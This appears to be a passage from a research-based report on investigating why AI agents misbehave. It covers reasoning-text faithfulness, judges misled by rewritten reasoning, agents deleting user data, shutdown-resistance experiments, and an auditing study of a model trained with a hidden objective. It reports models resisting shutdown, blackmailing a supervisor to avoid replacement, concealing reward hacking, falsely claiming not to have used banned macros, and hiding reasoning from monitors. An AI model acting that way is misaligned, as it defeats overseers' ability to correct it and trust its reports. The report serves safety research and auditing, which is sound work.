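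Omissions also occur when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. The facts about the rivers can't have produced both answers, though either transcript might look reasonable on its own.

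### Allowing for chance

In this experiment, a chance change in the model's answer can look like the hint's influence. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) reports a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 difficult science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and answered 16 of those correctly on the second. If the second prompt had included a hint pointing to the right answer, all 16 changes would have looked like the hint's influence, and the model would have seemed unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though it hadn't needed it.

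Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which makes a coincidental match less likely. But Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the 10,276 switches could still be due to chance.

Repeated runs help. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out what they can establish. Suppose a researcher asks one question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one:

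| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Hinted answer given | 10 | 40 |
| Hint's influence visible in the reasoning behind that answer | Not applicable | 24 |

Ignoring sampling error, about 10 of the 40 hinted answers might have occurred anyway, so the hint caused at least 30, but nobody can tell which ones. If it caused exactly 30 and all 24 revealing texts accompany those answers, the reasoning revealed the cause in 24 of 30 cases, or 80%. But a text can also reveal a hint when the model would have given the same answer without it. If 10 of the 24 texts are like this, the reasoning revealed the cause in only 14 of 30 cases, or 47%.

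In general, let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of the hinted answer without and with the hint, and let m be the share of hinted answers whose reasoning reveals the hint's influence. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the rate r at which the reasoning reveals the hint when the hint was the cause satisfies

max(0, (m + R − 1)/R) ≤ r ≤ min(1, m/R)

Here R is 0.75 and m is 0.6, which gives the same 47% and 80%. More runs would make these two limits more precise but wouldn't make them converge. The limits are equal only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

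Fu and colleagues point out that a widely used measure from OpenAI gives an upper limit, so it can overstate how much the reasoning reveals. OpenAI's researchers have corrected a related problem. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that, in a limited number of runs, about half of the hints with no real effect will appear to have a positive one. They now use some of the runs to decide which hints had an effect and the rest to measure how well the reasoning reveals it.

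### When the model needs its written reasoning

METR accepts that nobody should take reasoning text at face value, but argues that the hint experiments make it look less useful than it is. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, so its reasoning text can easily leave the hint out. METR compares reasoning text to a scratchpad. If a task is too hard for the model to do without one, the text should contain signs of the work.

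To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, and added clues to the answers. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR also asked each model to answer each clue without reasoning. If the model assigned the right answer a probability of 1% or less, METR classified the clue as requiring written reasoning.

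In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem. Professional testers spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would make the models hide their use of clues. They had some success with easy clues but none with hard ones.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven newer models in October, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them also followed simple hints, often without saying so. When a hint was complex, most models followed it without saying so only about as often as they gave the hinted answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always disclosed them.

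This is strong evidence that models write down work they can't do otherwise, but METR's standard allows the model to misstate where the work came from. In one example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the calculation is visible. A reader could tell that something other than the original problem had produced the answer, but would be misled about where the numbers came from.

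METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect the use of a clue without seeing the prompt. o3 detected 99.3% of cases, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial, but wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs without a clue. The test was easier than a real audit because the runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, while those without clues used problems it sometimes could. METR had also instructed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

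Guan and colleagues likewise separate faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can predict some property of the model's behavior from its reasoning. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves its reasoning incomplete, but anyone who knows that fact can still follow it. Monitorability is the more useful measure for a company trying to catch misbehavior. The Northgate reviewer also needs to know why the agent skipped the usual review. A monitor could correctly report that it did so without being able to tell whether the due date or the small print was the cause.

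The reply is also weakest for cases like hers. METR expects reasoning text to be least reliable for simple influences, such as a bias in reviewing résumés or a tendency to agree with the user. Obeying one line of small print is similarly simple, since it takes no calculation. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, spent days planning how to fool a scorer, and they would have struggled to do that without writing the plan down. Their reasoning is therefore good evidence that they had such a plan, but weaker evidence about which of several stated reasons led an agent to join the attack.

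### How training changes the text

METR's reply holds only while models need to write down their reasoning for the task in question, and that is changing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means Astra solves about half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, Astra may not need written reasoning for a task where Sol did.

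Astra's reasoning also reveals less than Sol's in OpenAI's own tests, mostly because Astra writes less of it. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared texts of similar length, but it remained in a test of health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning left out that influence and gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues found the same kind of omission in 2023 in far less capable models.

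Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. One danger it was studying was that models might learn to control what they write there. The AI Security Institute has since found that Astra obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute didn't test whether Astra uses this ability to hide anything.

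If developers reward a model for reasoning that a monitor doesn't flag, the model may learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which this kind of training encouraged models to conceal reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a method the developers didn't intend. Guan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's policy is to try not to train on reasoning text, so that the text stays informative.

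Rewarding only the final answer doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will show why it chose that answer, either. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, as Young describes them, models trained this way learned to exploit hints for reward, but the hints appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Other training has made models' reasoning more likely to reveal what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, with an ordinary DeepSeek model. When a cue in the prompt influenced the answer, the reasoning model described that influence 59% of the time and the ordinary model 7%. Fu and colleagues trained models on pairs of tasks with and without an added influence, using three methods that encouraged the models to describe its role. All three methods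 generally improved the models' scores.

The scores can still mislead. In one of these tests on logic problems with planted answers, a small model's score rose by 12.45 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit but fell by 6.22 points when they used the lower one. The model may have become better at mentioning hints, but not the hints that changed its answers. An auditor who reads that a model "discloses its influences" should ask which limit the developer used.

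### Judges who believe the reasoning

An omission does less harm if the reader compares the reasoning with the agent's actions. Companies increasingly give that job to AI judges, which read a transcript and decide whether the agent completed its task. The examiners in the aider study often missed alterations to logs. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much false reasoning text can sway a judge when the transcript also contains the evidence against it.

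The experiment used 800 transcripts of agents doing tasks on websites. Each contained screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning. A model rewrote the reasoning at every step and left the screenshots and actions unchanged. Nine models then judged the original and rewritten versions. Only the reasoning differed, so any systematic change in the verdicts came from it.

In one task, a user wanted a hotel package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the error in the original transcript and judged the task a failure. The rewritten transcript still contained the click on March 31, but its reasoning included claims that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed it. Given this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the task a success.

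Invented progress of this kind misled the judges most. For two of them, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, it raised the share of failed tasks that they wrongly passed by 20 to 30 percentage points. More confident wording, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. An explicit warning not to trust the agent's reasoning only partly helped, cutting the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 points to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now well behind the best, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

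### The apology after the deletion

Reasoning text at least comes before the action. After an accident, people often ask the agent for an explanation, and it usually gives one.

On April 25, 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of how an AI coding agent had destroyed three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the coding tool, Cursor, and the model, Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the agent apologized afterward.

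Even a sealed copy of the apology would be evidence only of what the model wrote, not of what caused the deletion. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the harness sends the model a new input, usually the earlier transcript followed by the question, and the model writes a reply that fits it. The transcript already shows that the deletion was a disaster, and the model has learned from many human apologies what people write after a disaster.

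The question can also shape the answer. An agent asked why it ignored its safety rules will probably write about ignoring them, even if it had misread the name of a database and thought the rules didn't apply. Readers may treat this answer as a confession. But a person who confesses usually remembers the act, whereas the agent may have only the investigator's transcript to go on.

Some of what an agent writes after an accident is easy to check. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds and then reported that it had broken something (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The developer could confirm this report of an event by looking at the disk.

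The disk also helped to explain the deletion. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to remove. An engineer could test this explanation by running the same cleanup commands on a similar set of folders, without asking the agent. This would explain how the commands reached the live files, but not why the model failed to check for pointers first.

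For PocketOS, too, a reliable log of commands could settle what deleted the data, when, and with whose credentials. Those facts would matter more to the dispute over responsibility than the agent's apology. For example, if the credentials allowed the agent to delete a live database, somebody had granted that permission.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

An apology would be better evidence if the model could examine what had happened inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by planting internal states with known content. Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) for a passage in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for ordinary text to get a pattern associated with capitals. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations during an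 unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes did so before writing anything that could have given the concept away, so they can't have inferred it from their own words. But Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even when they succeeded, the models often added details Lindsey could not verify, such as how intense the thought felt, and they may have made these up.

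Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the apology. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it.

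The model's answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the transcript, so a later explanation can contain some information that the investigator doesn't have. But the model hadn't chosen the word in either case, and planting a state was enough to make it claim that it had. A statement of intention can therefore seem sincere and still be false, even when it reflects something real inside the model.

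Lindsey counts a report as genuinely introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and draws on that state directly rather than on the model's earlier output. Many apologies could fail the last test. If an agent reads in the transcript that it ran a delete command without listing the files first, and then writes that it failed to check, it has made an inference that an investigator could make from the same transcript.

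A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar test on an open model with 32 billion parameters. When the researchers simply asked whether someone had injected a concept, the probability of a "yes" rose from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. The model detected injections much better with different prompts. Its denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing influenced it, since it might have answered a different question more accurately.

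An investigator can still use an agent's explanation to form hypotheses. If the PocketOS agent had written that it mistook the live database for a test copy, she could recreate the situation in an isolated system and run the same model many times, with and without a label clearly marking the database as live. If the label made deletions much rarer, the confusion was probably part of the cause. If it made no difference, she would have reason to doubt the explanation, even though the record of it was genuine.

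## The shutdown experiments: testing a motive by rerunning the recorded situation

An investigator can test a supposed motive the same way she would test a supposed mistaken belief. She recreates the situation, changes what the agent stood to gain, and reruns the model many times. Researchers did this in 2025 for models that had interfered with their own shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI, had models solve a series of math problems on an isolated computer, running a small program to fetch each one. Partway through, a notice warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. The model could make the request and be unable to finish, or it could disable the script and continue. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports the results for 13 models. With no instruction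 about how to treat the notice, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

A transcript of such a run is consistent with at least three motives. The model may have been trying to keep itself running, or to finish the problems regardless of what anyone said about shutdown. It may also have been trying to follow the user's instructions but been unsure what they required, since the user had also asked for all the answers.

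### Changing the instruction

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each of five versions 1,000 times. The three middle columns show what each motive predicts, if it is strong enough to outweigh the model's tendency to follow instructions:

| Version | Wants to keep running | Wants to finish the task | Wants to obey, unsure of priorities | Gemini complied |
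|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown notice only | Resists | Resists | May resist | 7% |
| User asks it beforehand to allow a shutdown | Resists | Resists | Resists less | 84% |
| User puts this above all other instructions and explains how to comply | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | Resists | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | Resists | Complies | Complies | 100% |

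The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The researchers counted only immediate compliance, so a model that paused to save its answers failed. The 7% therefore isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, which count only runs where the model avoided the shutdown.

In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the bare notice, its reasoning text had raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real puzzle. Reasoning text can leave out what produced an action, but the researchers could test whether confusion was the cause without trusting the text. The clearer instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

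This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive. It is weaker evidence that the model was merely confused, because the new wording made the order stronger as well as clearer. A model that wanted to stay on to finish its task might still have obeyed an explicit command. The last version doesn't separate confusion from a drive to finish either, since both predict compliance once the answers are in. The model could also have had a mild preference for staying on that the instructions outweighed each time.

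### Palisade's reply and later results

One of Palisade's researchers replied that the team had never claimed the models had a survival motive, and agreed that much of the resistance to shutdown came from something like a drive to complete the task. The remaining disagreement was about how well clear instructions prevent the resistance.

In Palisade's results, a request to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the user added that the shutdown should be allowed even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the user put the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the 67%, because the user had already said how to resolve the conflict.

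A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organization, repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini. With Palisade's wording, which already asked the model to allow a shutdown even if it hadn't finished, o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording based on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

Thorstad thinks all this is weak evidence about how models would behave when the stakes are catastrophic. Palisade studied one task, in which finishing the problems harmed nobody, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

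The Palisade researcher also pointed out that somebody who searches long enough can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so readers need to know how hard the researchers looked. When a company investigates its own agent, an auditor should likewise ask how many versions of the situation it tried. If it tried fifty altered versions of the Northgate payment and reported only the one that made the agent look innocent, the report would be little evidence of why the agent acted.

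An explanation that fits the math problems may not fit other cases. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and faced no conflict except the threat of replacement. The experimenters suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion about the setup all contributed.

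Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the cause might be imitation of human protectiveness, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Rerunning the situation with a human under threat instead of a model could also help here. If the models protected the human just as readily, solidarity among AIs would be a poor explanation.

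### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that makes such comparisons exact. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

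In symbols, let π be the policy the agent followed and π̂ an alternative. U stands for the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is by the agent's own standards, and E for an average over chance events. Y is a set of outcomes, and W specifies the chance circumstances in which the agent meant to bring them about. The central condition is

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances W, the outcomes in Y were fixed as they would have been under π. A further condition requires that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would suffice, which excludes side effects.

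To apply this to the shutdown case, suppose that a model gets a utility of 1 if it achieves its aim and 0 otherwise:

| Model's aim | Blocks the shutdown | Complies | Complies, with all answers guaranteed | Complies, but the machine is guaranteed to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the problems | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep running | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, complying is as good as blocking in both rows, so both models intended to stay on, one as a means and the other as an end. Ward and colleagues reach the same result for a robot that has to fetch coffee and resists being switched off before it does. Asking whether the model intended to avoid shutdown therefore can't settle the dispute. The column with guaranteed answers does distinguish the two aims, and DeepMind's version, in which the shutdown follows the task, nearly creates that situation.

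No log contains an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behavior. Let M be the situation and Γ(M) the policy that the agent adopts in it. The agent intended the outcomes if, for a minimal choice of Y and W,

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W})

This means the agent acts differently once someone else has secured the outcomes. The two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes and switches to the alternative whenever it would be at least as good. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well language models fit the description.

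They apply the test to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the far right of the level. A log of its ordinary play would show it reaching coin after coin. But when the researchers put a coin in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level. The goal of collecting coins was therefore not enough to explain its behavior. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course when the coin moved.

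The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped when he no longer needed teaching. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive and so alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. An investigator who changes a recorded situation has to check whether the new wording also gives the model other information.

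In the Northgate case, she could tell the agent that a manager has already closed the ticket without revealing much else. But telling it that someone has already settled the debt would warn it that paying would be a mistake, and an agent with almost any motive might then stop.

### What the record must preserve

The investigator needs the full text that the model received, including the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the earlier conversation and any reasoning text that the harness passed back to the model. A summary could omit a sentence that affected the model's behavior. In DeepMind's experiments, one sentence about priorities helped raise compliance from 84% to 100%. A matching input hash can confirm that she has the right text, provided the hash covers all of it.

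She also needs the same model. In 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search initially missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. After finding them in August, Anthropic identified a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A rerun of that incident would need the early version, because later training may have changed the behavior in question. She could identify the version from an attested hash of the weights, but not from a name in a log alone.

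The record should also include the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next word, and any limits on how long it may reason. It should include the harness's version too, because harnesses cut and rearrange text before a model reads it.

Tool responses are harder to reproduce. The investigator can replay the recorded ones up to the point of the change. After that, the agent may do something new, such as looking up the approval rules, and the log has no response to a call the original agent never made. She therefore needs a working copy of the tools and data, including a practice version of the bank that can't send real money. Palisade needed only a few scripts on an isolated computer, but a company's accounting system is far more difficult to rebuild as it was on the day the agent acted.

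The copy also has to be convincing, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 attempted the most serious of several unsanctioned actions in the institute's cybersecurity tests that year, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic both investigated why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, good behavior in a rerun would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

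### One hundred reruns

Even a perfect reconstruction won't produce the same action every time, because models generate text partly at random. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. A single rerun would probably have shown nothing wrong, so the investigator has to compare rates over many runs.

In BlueDot's experiment, o4-mini resisted shutdown in 15 of 100 runs with the original wording and in none of 100 with the clarified wording. If the wording made no difference, the chance of all 15 cases falling in the first group would be less than 1 in 50,000, so the new wording clearly mattered. But the behavior may not be gone, because a model that resists 3% of the time would still show no resistance in 100 runs about one time in twenty. DeepMind's 1,000 runs without a failure lower this upper limit on the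 plausible failure rate to about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that faced the situation a million times would still fail about 3,000 times.

Now suppose that the Northgate reviewer has everything she needs and runs three versions, 100 times each:

| Version | Payments without a manager's review |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 |
| Small print removed | 12 |
| Ticket already closed | 57 |

Removing the small print lowered the rate by 48 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true difference probably lies between about 36 and 60 points, so the small print is a cause of such payments. Closing the ticket lowered the rate by only 3 points, and the true effect could be anything from a 17-point fall to an 11-point rise. A strong wish to close tickets looks unlikely, but a weak one remains possible. She would need more than 4,000 runs of each version to reliably detect a real difference of 3 points.

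These rates describe what the model tends to do, but she asked about one payment. The agent might have made it even without the small print, as it did in 12 of 100 reruns. Fu and colleagues' reasoning about hints applies here too. If the rates are exact, the small print made the difference in at least 48 of the 60 payments, so the chance that it did so in the original case is at least 80%. If the agent had paid in 50 of the 100 reruns without the small print, that minimum would be only 17%. In that case, she could still prove with enough reruns that the small print influences the model, but the small print might well have had nothing to do with this payment.

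Recording the model's random numbers doesn't remove the difficulty. On suitable hardware, they might let her reproduce the original run exactly. But deleting the small print changes the probabilities of the next words, so the same random numbers can select different words for reasons unrelated to the payment. Ward and colleagues define intention within particular chance circumstances, and there is no agreed way to hold those circumstances fixed when the prompt changes.

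The situation can't be rerun if the model is unavailable, as the main model in the Hugging Face break-in is. Rerunning it on a related model is a poor substitute because models can respond very differently, so a successor's behavior is mostly evidence about the successor. Given the same request to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted, while Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs.

### A motive planted in training

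The researchers in the shutdown experiments had a short list of motives to test. An auditor of a real model may have no such list, and nobody can tell her afterward whether her answer is right. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with both problems in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it.

The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the model first read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal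 this. A transcript in which it added chocolate to an omelette would look like a cooking mistake, and no single conversation would reveal that the same objective also led it to leave out medical advice.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but one team with only conversational access is too few to show how much. The comparison also can't show whether the weights or the data helped more, and the data included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting.

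In later tests, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, but only if the developers had trained the tool on data that included the planted documents. The tool may therefore have worked largely as a way of searching the training data, which would help little with a motive that no document describes.

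### From activations to text

The newer tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's activations into sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model. One, the verbalizer (AV), turns an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor (AR), sees only that text and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average error

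L = E[‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²]

If the text omits something important about the activation, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error rises. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors using these autoencoders found the planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Without the autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is progress on the harder version of the problem, but the auditors still missed a deliberately planted motive in at least 85% of attempts. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned indirectly from the documents used to plant the motive.

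For a reviewer with a sealed transcript, this approach has an advantage over a rerun because it involves no new random choices. The transcript doesn't contain the activations behind the original action, but she can recompute them almost exactly by feeding the recorded text back through the model. She would need the complete text, including the raw reasoning, and the provider's cooperation, because companies seldom release the weights of their leading models.

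An auditor might need to know whether an agent lied, and one published case addresses a similar question. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. From the transcript, it could have been hiding the tool's result or trusting its own arithmetic. The translated activations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later drew on that answer. They contained references to deception only when it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed the early calculation.

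In another case, the tool's output suggested deception. A task prohibited macros, which are stored sequences of commands. Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The model's written output contained no explanation, but the translated activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

An idea found in the activations may not have produced the action, but researchers can test whether it did by changing it. In one experiment, they asked Opus for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a rule rewarding even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's text for one point in the prompt, replaced "reward" with "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then gave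 odd numbers much more often. This counterfactual rerun, with the change made inside the model, supports the view that the promised reward led Opus to give even numbers. But the task was artificial, and small changes to the prompt could alter the behavior.

The developers acknowledge that the translations are often wrong. The verbalizer sometimes describes phrases that don't appear in the text the model read. A reader can catch these errors by checking the transcript, but can't check an invented claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighboring points. They treat the output as hypotheses to confirm by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so reading its output for every step of a long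 transcript would be impractical.

Other tools have similar problems. The J++ lens reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it improves on an earlier version in which noisy measurements had distorted the results, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Demand for these tools is growing faster than their reliability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of misbehavior often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.
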